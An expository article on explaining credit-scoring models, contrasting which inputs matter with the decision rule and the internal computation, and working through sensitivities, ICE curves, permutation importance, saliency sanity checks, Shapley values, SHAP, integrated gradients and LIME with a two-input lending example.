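# Which inputs a model uses, and why knowing them does not explain how it decides

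## Three questions about a model's inputs

A credit-scoring model takes facts about a loan applicant as inputs and turns them into a number, which a lender uses to decide whether to lend. After a refusal, the lender's staff can often work out which inputs affected the number, such as the applicant's income or a record of missed payments. But they can't tell from this alone how the model combines those inputs, or which steps inside the model combine them.

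### From an application to a decision

Lenders keep their data in a table with one row per applicant and one column per fact. Each column is an input variable, also called a feature. Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Credit where credit is due*, built a small credit model for an experiment at the Financial Conduct Authority, a UK financial regulator. Their applicant profiles included facts such as self-reported annual income, total credit card limit, the percentage of available credit in use, and the number of debt collection accounts from the last 24 months.

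The researchers' model predicted whether a person would miss a scheduled payment within the next twelve months. They built it with supervised machine learning instead of writing its rules by hand. In this method, a training procedure uses past customers' records and adjusts the model until its predictions fit the recorded outcomes. Developers who work this way know how they trained a model but may still have to find out what it learned.

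*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) represents an applicant as a list of numbers x, one per input, and the model as a function f that returns a single number f(x), the score. A lender approves applicants who score at or above a threshold and refuses the rest. This step discards information. With a threshold of 60, applicants who score 59 and 5 are both refused, so an input can change a score by 54 points without changing the decision.

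Some models are simple enough to read. A short decision tree, for example, is a series of if-then tests that anyone can follow to see how it reaches a decision about an applicant. Lenders now also use models that nobody can read this way. In *AI's impact on banking*, a European Central Bank (ECB) newsletter article, Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025) report a strong increase in European banks' use of AI, including for credit scoring, between 2023 and 2024. The 13 banks in their workshops, a sample they warn against generalising from, scored credit mainly with models based on decision trees. Such methods, including gradient boosting, can add up the outputs of many trees, so there is no single path to follow.

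The model in *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) adds a machine-learned correction to a logistic regression, a classical model whose coefficients are the weights of its inputs. Where the correction dominates an applicant's result, the coefficients no longer explain it, and the researchers switch to SHAP, a method that divides a score among the inputs. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) names SHAP and a similar tool, LIME, as the two after-the-fact methods that credit-scoring researchers mostly study. In *Managing explanations* (2025), a Bank for International Settlements paper, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of UK financial firms in which SHAP and rankings of feature importance were the most common tools. The next round of that survey found 86% of 196 respondents using AI, compared with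 75% in 2024, though both the respondents and the questions had changed, according to The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). US lenders also list inputs because the law requires them to give refused applicants the principal reasons for the decision.

### One decision or the whole model, outputs or internals

A local explanation covers one applicant's result, and a global explanation covers the model's behaviour across many applicants. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues think customers who want to understand a credit decision mostly need a local explanation, while developers, validators and regulators need a global one. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) divides the audiences in much the same way and includes the staff who operate a system among those who need local explanations.

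A local and a global explanation can differ about the same input. Belton and colleagues built a decision tree that included income among its variables. In one test case, the tree refused an applicant solely because of debt collection accounts, without using the applicant's income of £180,000 or the fact that they were using only 11% of their available credit. A global explanation of the tree would include income, even though income played no part in this refusal.

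Investigators also differ in what they can access. Some can only submit applications, real or invented, and record the scores, so the model is a black box to them. Others can inspect the model's parameters, which are the numbers set during training, and its activations, which are the intermediate values it computes while processing an application. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research into how neural networks work, calls the study of input–output pairs behavioural and the study of parameters and activations mechanistic.

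A lender does not always have the choice. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out that vendors may refuse to disclose how a model works to the firms that license it. In the 2024 UK survey, half the respondents said they only partly understood the AI technologies they used, because third parties had supplied the models.

### Inputs, rule and computation

Three questions about a model need separate answers:

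1. Which inputs affect the score?
2. What decision rule combines them? The decision rule is the full relation between inputs and score: what the model would output for every combination of inputs.
3. What internal computation carries the rule out? The internal computation is the series of steps inside the model that produces the score.

Answering a later question on this list also answers the earlier ones. Someone who knows the whole computation can run it on any application to recover the rule, and someone who knows the whole rule can see which inputs make a difference. But each answer is compatible with many answers to the next question. Barez and colleagues place SHAP and LIME at the first question, because these methods identify the inputs that matter but leave out the computation that links inputs to outputs.

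Official terminology does not match these questions. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues use "explainability" for why a model produced an output and "interpretability" for how it arrived there, and they note that NIST, the US standards institute, gives the two words roughly opposite meanings. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) describes a model's inner workings as "how inputs mapped to outputs", which merges the decision rule (how scores vary with inputs) with the computation (the steps inside the network). The distinction matters because the two are not equally difficult to study, and firms at those roundtables called the traditional emphasis on inner workings untenable for increasingly complex models.

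Banks' descriptions of their AI systems contain the same ambiguity. According to the ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), most of the 13 banks said they could explain in detail how these systems reach decisions. Some could explain an output by its risk drivers "but not the detailed decision process". Those banks can answer the question about inputs, but the "process" they cannot explain could be the rule, the computation or both. The ECB found no shared understanding among the banks of what explainability means in practice.

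In their experiment, Belton and colleagues separated information about a model's inputs from its decision rule. One group of participants saw which inputs the model used, how important each was, and the direction of its effect. Another group saw the same information, some background on the data, and the exact rule, in the form "if X is greater than Y, then accept".

### Three rules for the same two inputs

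A model with two inputs is enough to show the gaps. Let income, I, and payment history, P, each run from 0 (poor) to 1 (good), and let approval need 60 points. Here are three rules that a lender's model might have learned:

- The additive rule, 40I + 40P. Each input earns points on its own, and strength in one can partly make up for weakness in the other.
- The both-needed rule, 80IP. The inputs multiply, so a zero in either one brings the score to zero.
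- The either-suffices rule, 80(I + P − IP). A full mark in either input earns all 80 points, and the subtraction stops an applicant who is strong in both from collecting them twice.

The four extreme applicants score as follows.

| Applicant | I | P | Additive | Both-needed | Either-suffices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor income, poor history | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Good income, poor history | 1 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 80 |
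| Poor income, good history | 0 | 1 | 40 | 0 | 80 |
| Good income, good history | 1 | 1 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

All three rules give 80 to the applicant with (1, 1) and 0 to the applicant with (0, 0). An auditor who had seen only those two applicants could correctly report that each model uses income and payment history, but could not tell the models apart. An applicant with income 0 and payment history 1 scores 40 under the additive rule, 0 under the both-needed rule and 80 under the either-suffices rule. The lenders using the first two rules refuse this applicant, and the lender using the third approves.

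The rules are harder to tell apart by their decisions than by their scores. The additive and both-needed rules approve and refuse the same people in the table, so telling them apart by decisions requires an applicant with intermediate inputs. An applicant with 0.8 on both inputs scores 64 points and gets a loan under the additive rule, but scores 51.2 points and is refused under the both-needed rule.

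Real credit models show a similar pattern. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) compares LightGBM, a gradient-boosting program, with three large language models that assessed loans without any training examples for the task. The loan's risk sub-grade, interest rate and amount were important in every model. Yet for some inputs, values that pushed one model's assessment up pushed another's down. These results come from SHAP, which does not recover a model's full rule. Still, opposite patterns from the same method are good evidence that the models' rules differ, and a list of the important inputs would not have shown that difference.

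Suppose an investigator knows the full rule, and it is the either-suffices rule. The investigator still doesn't know how the program computes it. One program could add I and P, subtract their product and multiply by 80. Another could calculate the shortfalls, 1 − I and 1 − P, multiply them, subtract the result from 1 and multiply by 80. For an applicant with I = 0.8 and P = 0.5, the adding program gets a sum of 1.3 and a product of 0.4, and subtracts to get 0.9. The shortfall program gets 0.2 and 0.5, multiplies them to get 0.1, and subtracts that from 1 to get 0.9. Both output 72. They agree for every other applicant too, because 1 − (1 − I)(1 − P) equals I + P − IP. The investigator therefore could not tell which program a lender runs from any number of test applications, and would have to look inside it.

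Some methods for dividing a score among inputs ignore this difference by design. Sarpong and Commey list "implementation invariance" as one property such a method may have. It means that if two models always give the same output for the same inputs, the method must assign each input the same contribution in both models.

If two models give the same scores everywhere, an applicant has no reason to care how they compute them. But an investigator sees a complex model's scores only on the cases someone tested. Barez and colleagues warn that two models with identical input–output behaviour may run on very different computations, one using features that generalise and the other using brittle shortcuts. Strictly speaking, if a shortcut fails on new cases, the models have different decision rules, and the tests missed the inputs where they differ. The computation is useful evidence here because how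 a model scored the tested applicants can give grounds for predicting how it will score the rest.

### Whether the decision was justified

A complete account of a model can leave open whether its decisions are good. Under the both-needed rule, the applicant with poor income and a perfect payment history scores 0. If the lender published the inputs, the formula and the program, every question about the model would have an answer. But whether people in this position repay their loans is a question about borrowers, and whether a lender should turn them away is partly a question of law and ethics.

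Belton and colleagues built several such failures into their test cases, counting a decision as correct when it matched their own predictions of missed payments. In one case, the model refused an applicant because of a false input, a debt collection account that did not exist. In another, the tree's structure kept the model from considering an income of £280,000. The researchers classed the refusal of the applicant with £180,000 as an error in the logic itself, because the tree had relied too heavily on debt collections. Checking only whether the tree had followed its own rule would not have revealed this error.

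## Measuring how the score responds when one input changes

The most direct way to find out whether an input affects a score is to change that input, keep the rest of the application the same and run the model again. The size of the change in the score is the model's sensitivity to the input. Several methods measure this sensitivity, and they differ in how far they move the input and whether they cover one applicant or many.

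### Steps, slopes and replacements

Let v be an applicant's value for the input under study, and let r stand for all of the applicant's other values, so that the score is f(v, r). Adding a step of size h to the input changes the score by

f(v + h, r) − f(v, r)

Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues (2022) call this a forward marginal effect in *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions*. Computing it only requires choosing a step and running the model twice, so it works on a black box. The result is the number of points by which a particular applicant's score would have changed with, for example, £5,000 more income. If I = 1 stands for an income of £100,000, then £5,000 is a step of 0.05, which adds 2 points under the additive rule.

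Dividing that change by h and letting h shrink towards zero gives the derivative, which is the slope of the score at the applicant's current value:

limit, as h → 0, of [f(v + h, r) − f(v, r)] / h

The derivative measures, in points per unit of input, how fast the score starts to change as the input moves from its current value. The list of derivatives for all the inputs is the gradient. For a neural network, software can compute the gradient in a single backward pass from the output to the inputs, but this requires access to the network's parameters. Someone without access can approximate each derivative by changing that input very slightly and measuring the change in the score, if the model reports scores precisely enough.

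In the running example, the derivative with respect to income is 40 under the additive rule, 80P under the both-needed rule and 80(1 − P) under the either-suffices rule. Each rule is symmetric in the two inputs, so the derivatives with respect to payment history are the same with I in place of P. If an applicant's two inputs are equal, the two derivatives are equal under each rule.

| Applicant (I, P) | Additive | Both-needed | Either-suffices |
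|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 40 | 0 | 80 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| (1, 1) | 40 | 80 | 0 |

An auditor who tested the either-suffices model on the applicant at (0, 0) would find it highly sensitive to both inputs, while one who tested it at (1, 1) would find it sensitive to neither. Both would be right about the applicant they tested, but a derivative uses only the scores of applicants arbitrarily close to that one, so it guarantees nothing about applicants further away. Inferring the rule is even harder from the middle row, because at (0.5, 0.5) the three models have identical gradients even though they give the applicant 40, 20 and 60 points.

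A third option is to replace the input with a reference value b, such as zero or the average, and record how much of the score disappears:

f(v, r) − f(b, r)

The result is again in points. In *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) mention two earlier uses of this idea, covering patches of an image and introducing virtual mutations at single positions in a DNA sequence. Each replacement needs its own run of the model, which gets slow when there are thousands of inputs. The result also depends on b, which the investigator has to choose. With b = 0, removing the income of the applicant at (1, 1) lowers the score by 40 points under the additive rule, 80 under the both-needed rule and 0 under the either-suffices rule.

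### Zero sensitivity to inputs that matter

The applicant's 80 points depend entirely on the two inputs, but testing them one at a time gives zero for each, because under the either-suffices rule the other input is still enough to earn all 80 points. These zeros are easy to misread as showing that neither input matters.

Shrikumar and colleagues describe a small neural network whose output rises with the sum of two inputs until the sum reaches 1, then levels off. When both inputs are 1, setting either one to 0 leaves the output unchanged, and the gradient is also zero. So if changing an input doesn't change an applicant's score, an auditor can't conclude that the model ignores that input, because another input may be keeping the score at the same level.

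The both-needed rule has the same problem at the other end of the scale. For the applicant at (0, 0), raising either input alone to 1 does not change the score, but raising both adds 80 points. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026), a paper on explaining language models, gives a similar example using a ReLU, a common network component that passes on positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The component adds two inputs and subtracts 2. At (0, 0) the result is −2, so the output and both derivatives are 0, although the output starts to rise once the inputs add up to more than 2. The paper adds that smoother components can create almost flat regions, where gradients are tiny instead of exactly zero.

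The score can also stop responding to a single input past a certain point, which is known as saturation. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, and stays at 1 for larger inputs. At an input of 2 the derivative is zero, even though reducing the input to 0 would reduce the output to 0. A credit model might work like this if it gave no points for income above £60,000. The derivative for an applicant on £90,000 would be zero, however many points the first £60,000 had added.

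Replacement handles saturation well, because a large enough step leaves the flat region. It doesn't help with backup, because it still changes only one input at a time. Scholbeck and colleagues extend their steps to several inputs at once, which would reveal the dependence in both of the lending cases above. But someone has to choose which inputs to change together, and a model with 20 inputs has more than a million possible groups. Shapley values and integrated gradients instead use cases that lie between the reference and the applicant.

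Gradients can also change abruptly. Shrikumar and colleagues describe a component that outputs zero until its input passes 10, after which the output rises by the same amount as the input. The gradient is 0 at an input of 9.99 and 1 at 10.01, though the outputs differ by only 0.01. Two nearly identical applicants on either side of such a threshold would get nearly identical scores but very different accounts of what their scores were sensitive to.

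### Trees, units and the size of the step

Derivatives are close to useless for credit models based on decision trees. A tree's output stays constant until an input crosses one of its thresholds, so the slope is zero for almost every applicant. Scholbeck and colleagues show this with a tree fitted to data that follow a curve. At an input of −2.5 the derivative is zero, but changing the input by 1 crosses a threshold and the prediction jumps. They recommend using steps like this instead of derivatives, which seems right for tree-based credit models.

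The measured response can depend heavily on how much the input is changed. Suppose a tree tests whether income is above £30,000, and an applicant earns £29,000. A raise of £500 has no effect on the score, but a raise of £2,000 may have a large one. Both results are correct, but a lender that reported only the first could give the impression that income was irrelevant.

The size of a derivative also depends on the input's units. In the additive rule, a derivative of 40 points per unit of I is 0.4 points per thousand pounds, or 0.0004 points per pound. Ranking inputs by the size of their derivatives means comparing points per pound with points per missed payment, and switching from pounds to thousands of pounds can change the order. A step avoids this problem if it represents the same real change in either unit. Scholbeck and colleagues give the example of body weight, where a step of 1 in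 kilograms has to become a step of 1,000 in grams. When no step is natural, they mention one standard deviation of the input as an option, which at least makes steps in different inputs comparable.

Large steps also have a drawback, because two scores don't show what happens between them. A gain of 20 points from £10,000 more income might build up steadily or come all at once at a threshold. Scholbeck and colleagues therefore pair each step with a measure of how well a straight line between the two endpoints fits the model's predictions along the way. *fmeffects* (2023), which describes software for the method, explains that a negative value means the line fits worse than a flat line at the average prediction.

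### Curves for one applicant and for everyone

Instead of choosing a step, an investigator can try every value. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, introduced the individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve, which plots

f(s, r)

as s runs over the input's whole range and r stays at one applicant's values. It takes many runs of the model but no access to its internals. The height of the curve is in points, and it gives the score this applicant would receive at every level of income. The earlier measures can all be read off it. A step or a replacement is the difference in height between two points on the curve, and the derivative is the slope at the applicant's own value.

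The partial dependence curve, which the statistician Jerome Friedman introduced in 2001, is the average of the ICE curves of all N applicants in a dataset:

(1/N) × [f(s, r₁) + f(s, r₂) + … + f(s, r_N)]

It shows the average score the model would give if everyone in the population had income s and nothing else about them changed.

Suppose half of a lender's applicants have a payment history of 0 and half have a payment history of 1. The income curves are then as follows.

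| Rule | Curve for P = 0 | Curve for P = 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 40I | 40 + 40I | 20 + 40I |
| Both-needed | 0 | 80I | 40I |
| Either-suffices | 80I | 80 | 40 + 40I |

All three averages are straight lines that rise 40 points from the lowest income to the highest. They start at different heights, but their shape does not distinguish the rules. The individual curves do distinguish them, because they run parallel under the additive rule, spread apart under the both-needed rule and meet under the either-suffices rule.

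Averaging can hide an effect. Goldstein and colleagues simulated 1,000 cases in which one input raised or lowered the outcome with equal strength, depending on the sign of another input. They trained a gradient-boosting model on the data, and its partial dependence curve for the first input was nearly flat. The ICE curves fell into two groups, one rising and one falling.

They found the same pattern in a clinical trial with 156 patients who received either cognitive therapy or the antidepressant paroxetine. On average, the choice of treatment made no difference to the model's predictions, so someone who looked only at the average would have concluded that the model did not use it. But for individual patients, it moved the predicted depression score by up to 3 points in either direction. The model generally predicted better results from therapy for married patients and from paroxetine for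 unmarried ones, though these predictions may not be right about the patients.

If a model uses only income and payment history, plotting the score against income for every possible payment history would show the full decision rule. This becomes impractical as inputs are added. With 20 inputs, the applicants in a real dataset cover only a small part of the possible combinations, and each curve shows how the score changes when one input varies for one of those applicants.

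### Shuffling a column

Permutation importance measures something different, namely how much the model's accuracy depends on an input. An investigator takes a table of past applicants, shuffles one column so that each person gets somebody else's value, and runs the model on the result. The importance of the input is

(error with the column shuffled) − (error with the original data)

Goldstein and colleagues trace the idea to Leo Breiman's 2001 work on random forests, models that combine many decision trees. The method needs data on many applicants and, unlike the methods above, a record of what happened to them, such as whether they repaid. The result is in the units of the error measure, for example percentage points of wrong predictions.

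Three hypothetical lenders each use a different one of the three rules. Each has equal numbers of the four extreme applicants, and each rule perfectly predicts repayment among that lender's own customers. Under the either-suffices rule, shuffling income doesn't change the decisions for the half of applicants with a good payment history, since the lender approves them anyway. For the other half, the decision depends on a randomly assigned income and is wrong half the time. Accuracy falls from 100% to 75%, so the importance of income is 25 percentage points. Under the additive and both-needed rules, the errors occur among the applicants with a good payment history instead, but the importance of income is still 25 points. Payment history also has an importance of 25 points under every rule. Lenders with identical importance rankings can therefore treat an applicant with one good input in opposite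 ways.

An input can be important to one accurate model and unimportant to another that predicts about as well, as Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018) point out in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*. They propose reporting the range of an input's importance across all the well-performing models of a given class. They applied this method to criminal records from Broward County, Florida, to study how much models that predict reoffending rely on sex and race. Even if race had low importance in one such model, other accurate models could still rely on it.

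### Applicants who do not exist

All of these procedures use the model to score people the investigator has made up. Some of them are unlike anyone in the data, such as an applicant with an income of £200,000 and a total credit limit of £500. This is most likely when inputs are correlated, because changing one without the other produces rare or impossible combinations.

Goldstein and colleagues built a dataset in which two inputs were never both positive, and trained a random forest on it. The model's predictions for cases where both were positive still rose smoothly with the first input. In a real dataset of 5,000 white wines, a neural network's predicted quality rating for many low-alcohol wines began to increase at high pH, where the dataset had no low-alcohol wines. Goldstein and colleagues suggest marking each case's actual input value on its curve, so that readers can see how far other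 points on the curve are from it.

A step can also move an input outside the range of the training data. Scholbeck and colleagues trained a random forest on inputs between −5 and 5, then measured the effect of adding 1. For every case above 4, the step ended outside the training range, and the measured effects became erratic. They advise shortening the step until it ends in a region with training data.

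The model would still output a score for an impossible applicant, so that score is part of its decision rule. But no past customer's data constrained the score during training, and future customers are unlikely to receive it. If the model appears sensitive to income only for impossible applicants, the finding has little to do with how it treats the people who apply.

### Randomising a model's weights

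By the late 2010s, researchers working on image classifiers had developed many variations on the gradient. They displayed the results as saliency maps, pictures that are brightest at the pixels that supposedly mattered most to the model's output. They often judged these methods by whether the maps looked sensible. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a harder test. If a map describes what a network has learned, destroying that learning should change the map.

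They worked mainly with Inception v3, a network trained to recognise objects in photographs. They replaced its weights with random numbers in 17 stages, starting at the output end, until no learned weights remained, and compared the maps at each stage with the originals. They also randomised one layer at a time, and repeated the tests on smaller networks that classified handwritten digits and items of clothing. In a second experiment, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained new networks until these had memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels. They then compared those networks' maps with maps from networks trained on the correct labels.

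Plain gradients passed, and so did GradCAM, which takes gradients at a late layer of the network instead of at the pixels. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values as it works backwards through the network, failed. Its maps stayed the same in the weight test no matter how much of the network was random. Guided GradCAM, which combines GradCAM with Guided Backpropagation, also failed.

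The results were mixed for integrated gradients and for a simpler method that multiplies each pixel's value by its gradient. In one example, the outline of a bird remained visible after Adebayo and colleagues had randomised many layers, but the signs of the values, which show whether a pixel raises or lowers the output, were scrambled almost as soon as the randomising began. Both methods multiply by the pixel values, so the original image remains visible even when the gradients are noise. Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, which outlines shapes without using any model, and got pictures strikingly similar to some of the saliency maps.

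This test can catch a method that ignores the model, but a method that passes may still give a misleading picture of it. For a weighted sum of inputs, the gradient is the list of weights, so it is bound to change when the weights are randomised, and it passes the test. Yet under the either-suffices rule, the gradient is zero for both inputs at (1, 1), even though either one is enough.

Later researchers questioned the failures too. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome of the weight test depended on the data. Both plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation passed on images built to contain several objects, only one of which determined the label. The paper concluded that the tests gave no reason to prefer one method to the other. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) agreed with the original work that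 methods which leave the gradients unmodified respond to randomised weights, but noted that results depend on how the weights are randomised.

The tests still became routine. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extended them to models that locate objects in images, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) used the weight test to check the maps from a new image classifier. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) cite the 2018 paper as evidence that saliency methods can produce similar maps for trained and randomised networks. Some of the methods do, but others passed, including the plain gradient, which is the simplest of them.

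## Dividing a score among the inputs

Sensitivities do not have to add up to the score. Under the both-needed rule, removing either input of the applicant at (1, 1) lowers the score from 80 to 0, so the two sensitivities add up to 160. Additive attribution methods avoid this by dividing a total among the inputs.

The total is the difference between two scores. One belongs to the applicant, x, and the other to a reference, b, which is another application, real or invented. Many papers call it the baseline. With d inputs, and φᵢ for the contribution of input i, the contributions have to satisfy

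φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_d = f(x) − f(b)

This requirement is called completeness. For the applicant at (1, 1) and the reference (0, 0), there are 80 points to divide under all three rules. Completeness allows any split that adds up to 80, such as 40 and 40, 80 and 0, or 100 and −20.

### Averaging over every order

An obvious approach is to change the reference into the applicant one input at a time and credit each input with the resulting change in the score. The contributions always add up to the difference between the two scores, because each step starts from the score where the last one ended. But they depend on the order in which the inputs are switched. Under the both-needed rule, switching income first moves the application from (0, 0) to (1, 0), which adds nothing, so payment history gets all 80 points. Switching payment history first gives all 80 to income.

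In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley solved the same problem for players who cooperate and have to divide what they win, by averaging over all the orders. The running example has two inputs, so there are only two orders to average. Each cell gives the points for income, then the points for payment history.

| Rule | Income switched first | History switched first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 40, 40 | 40, 40 | 40, 40 |
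| Both-needed | 0, 80 | 80, 0 | 40, 40 |
| Either-suffices | 80, 0 | 0, 80 | 40, 40 |

For the general formula, let F(S) be the score of a mixed application, with the applicant's values for the inputs in a group S and the reference values for the rest. The Shapley value of input i is

φᵢ = (1/d!) × Σ over all orders of [F(inputs before i, and i) − F(inputs before i)]

where d! is the number of orders. Many orders place the same group S before i and differ only in how they arrange the other inputs. There are |S|! ways to arrange the inputs before i and (d − |S| − 1)! ways to arrange those after it, so the same average is

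φᵢ = Σ over groups S without i of [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [F(S and i) − F(S)]

With three inputs, for example, an input comes first in two of the six orders and last in two, so its effect in each of those positions has a weight of 1/3. It comes second in the remaining two, once after each of the other inputs, so each of those effects has a weight of 1/6.

Shapley proved that this is the only formula with four properties, or axioms:

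- Efficiency: the contributions add up to the total, which is completeness again.
- Symmetry: two inputs get equal contributions if adding either one to any group of the others has the same effect.
- Dummy: an input that never changes the score, whichever group it joins, gets zero.
- Linearity: if one score is the sum of two others, its contributions are the sums of theirs.

The proof, which Sarpong and Commey outline, starts with simple scores that equal one point if every input in some group has the applicant's value, and zero otherwise. The dummy axiom gives zero to the inputs outside the group, and symmetry and efficiency divide the point equally among those inside. Any other F, minus its value at the reference, is a weighted sum of these scores, so linearity determines how it is divided. The either-suffices rule adds 80 points for income and 80 for payment history, then subtracts 80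 when the applicant has both. Half of that subtraction is assigned to income, which leaves it with 80 − 40 = 40. The equal split comes from the symmetry axiom, not from anything about lending.

### How SHAP estimates Shapley values

SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, is a family of procedures for computing Shapley values for a model's output. The number of groups of inputs these procedures must account for doubles with every extra input. Sarpong and Commey consider exact calculation generally infeasible for models with more than 20 inputs.

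SHAP also has to replace each absent input with some value. It usually takes these values from a sample of other cases, called the background data, and F(S) is the average score over these replacements. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an applicant with a good payment history, low savings and a large loan. To calculate F for payment history alone, SHAP keeps that value, fills in the savings and loan size of each background applicant in turn, and averages the model's outputs. This ignores any correlation between the inputs, and versions of SHAP that account for correlations can give different results.

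KernelSHAP, the version for black-box models, turns the calculation into a regression. It selects a sample of groups and computes F for each. It then fits a sum, φ₀ plus the φᵢ of every input in the group, to these values by weighted least squares. The weight of a group S is

(d − 1) / [(number of groups of that size) × |S| × (d − |S|)]

which is largest for groups that contain a single input or all but one. The fit has to match the empty group and the full group exactly, and this enforces completeness. Lundberg and Lee proved that a fit to all the groups gives exactly the Shapley values. A fit to a sample only estimates them.

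The number of model runs needed to explain one person's score is the number of groups multiplied by the number of background cases. Hwang and colleagues used up to 1,024 groups and 100 background cases, or about 100,000 runs per person. Explaining 9,000 people from a credit dataset took them about 24 hours on one graphics processor. TreeSHAP is much faster for models that add up decision trees. It uses the structure of the trees to compute exact Shapley values, and its running time grows with the number of trees and leaves and the square of the depth.

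### Adding up derivatives along a path

Shapley's orders change one input at a time. Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed in their 2017 paper, moves all the inputs together in a straight line from the reference to the applicant and adds up the derivatives on the way:

φᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [derivative of f with respect to input i, at b + t(x − b)] dt

Here t runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the applicant. Between (0, 0) and (1, 1) the line passes through the points (t, t), so P = t in the derivatives with respect to income, and the contributions of income are:

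- Additive: ∫₀¹ 40 dt = 40
- Both-needed: ∫₀¹ 80t dt = 40
- Either-suffices: ∫₀¹ 80(1 − t) dt = 40

By symmetry, payment history also gets 40. Under the rule where either input suffices, both derivatives are zero at (1, 1), but the integral includes the earlier part of the path, where the score is still rising.

Completeness follows from the chain rule. As t increases, the score changes at a rate equal to the sum over inputs of (xᵢ − bᵢ) times the score's derivative with respect to that input, and integrating this rate gives the total change. The same argument works for any path between the two applications, but the split depends on the path. Changing income first and then payment history, along the edges of the square, gives the contributions of one of Shapley's orders. Sundararajan and colleagues justify the straight line by further axioms, including one that requires equal contributions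 from two inputs with equal values and the same role in the model.

The two methods agree on the three lending rules because, under each rule, the score changes linearly with each input when the other is fixed. They can differ when the score is not linear in this way. For the rule 80I²P, the Shapley values are still 40 and 40, because the score stays at zero until both inputs are switched. Integrated gradients gives about 53 points to income and 27 to payment history.

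Software approximates the integral with a finite number of steps, typically between 20 and 300 according to Sarpong and Commey, and each step needs one gradient. *AGOP-IxG* (2026), a comparison of attribution methods for tabular data, used 50 steps and took the gradient at the far end of each. For the both-needed rule, this would give each input 40.8 points instead of 40, and the error would be detectable because the total would be 81.6 instead of 80. Integrated gradients is unsuitable for decision trees because their derivatives are zero almost everywhere, so the contributions would add up to zero even when the score had changed.

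### Fitting a simple model nearby

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, approximates the model near one applicant with a simpler model that people can read. It generates many variations on the application, scores them with the original model, and gives more weight to those closer to the applicant. It then fits a linear model g to the scores. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, write this as choosing the g that minimises

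Σ over variations z of [π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²] + Ω(g)

The weight π(z) falls with distance from the applicant at a rate the investigator sets, and Ω(g) penalises complicated models so that only a few inputs remain.

LIME outputs a list of slopes. In a narrow neighbourhood of (1, 1), with no penalty, these are close to the derivatives, for example 80 and 80 under the both-needed rule. LIME doesn't enforce completeness, and in this form it has no reference application. The width of the neighbourhood plays a similar role, since a wider one mixes in the model's behaviour further away.

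The methods need different information and have different costs.

| Method | What it needs | What it returns | Main cost per applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values | Scores for any application; a reference | Points per input that add up | 2^d model runs for one reference |
| KernelSHAP | Scores for any application; background data | Estimated Shapley values that add up | Sampled groups × background cases |
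| TreeSHAP | The structure of the trees | Exact Shapley values | A calculation on the trees, without listing groups |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients; a reference | Points per input that add up, with enough steps | One gradient per step |
| LIME | Scores for nearby applications; a neighbourhood width | Slopes that need not add up | One model run per variation, plus the fit |

*AGOP-IxG* used 1,000 variations of each case for LIME. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) says that LIME needs more computation than TreeSHAP and other specialised versions of SHAP, because of the sampling and fitting.

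### The reference is part of the question

Suppose the lender compares the applicant at (1, 1) with someone at (1, 0), who has the same good income but a poor payment history. Income no longer changes between the two applications, so it gets zero under every rule. Payment history gets the whole difference:

- Additive: 80 − 40 = 40
- Both-needed: 80 − 0 = 80
- Either-suffices: 80 − 80 = 0

Integrated gradients gives the same answers, because only payment history changes along the path. Sarpong and Commey use these two references for a simple product of two inputs, and they regard both answers as valid because each answers a different question. With (0, 0), the question is why the applicant scored more than someone with neither advantage, and with (1, 0), why the applicant scored more than someone on the same income. Under the either-suffices rule, the applicant did not score more than the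 person on the same income, so there is no difference to divide.

When SHAP uses background data, it in effect averages many such comparisons. The results change again if the background consists of the four extreme applicants in equal numbers.

| Reference | Additive | Both-needed | Either-suffices |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 40, 40 | 40, 40 | 40, 40 |
| (1, 0) | 0, 40 | 0, 80 | 0, 0 |
| All four extreme applicants | 20, 20 | 30, 30 | 10, 10 |

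The totals in the last row are 40, 60 and 20 points because the average background score is 40 under the additive rule, 20 under the both-needed rule and 60 under the either-suffices rule. An applicant who is strong in both inputs stands out most when few others in this population score well.

The reference can even change the sign of a contribution. Under the additive rule, with I = 1 again standing for £100,000, an applicant on £40,000 gets +4 points for income when compared with someone on £30,000, and −8 when compared with someone on £60,000. Saying that income counted in the applicant's favour is therefore incomplete without the reference.

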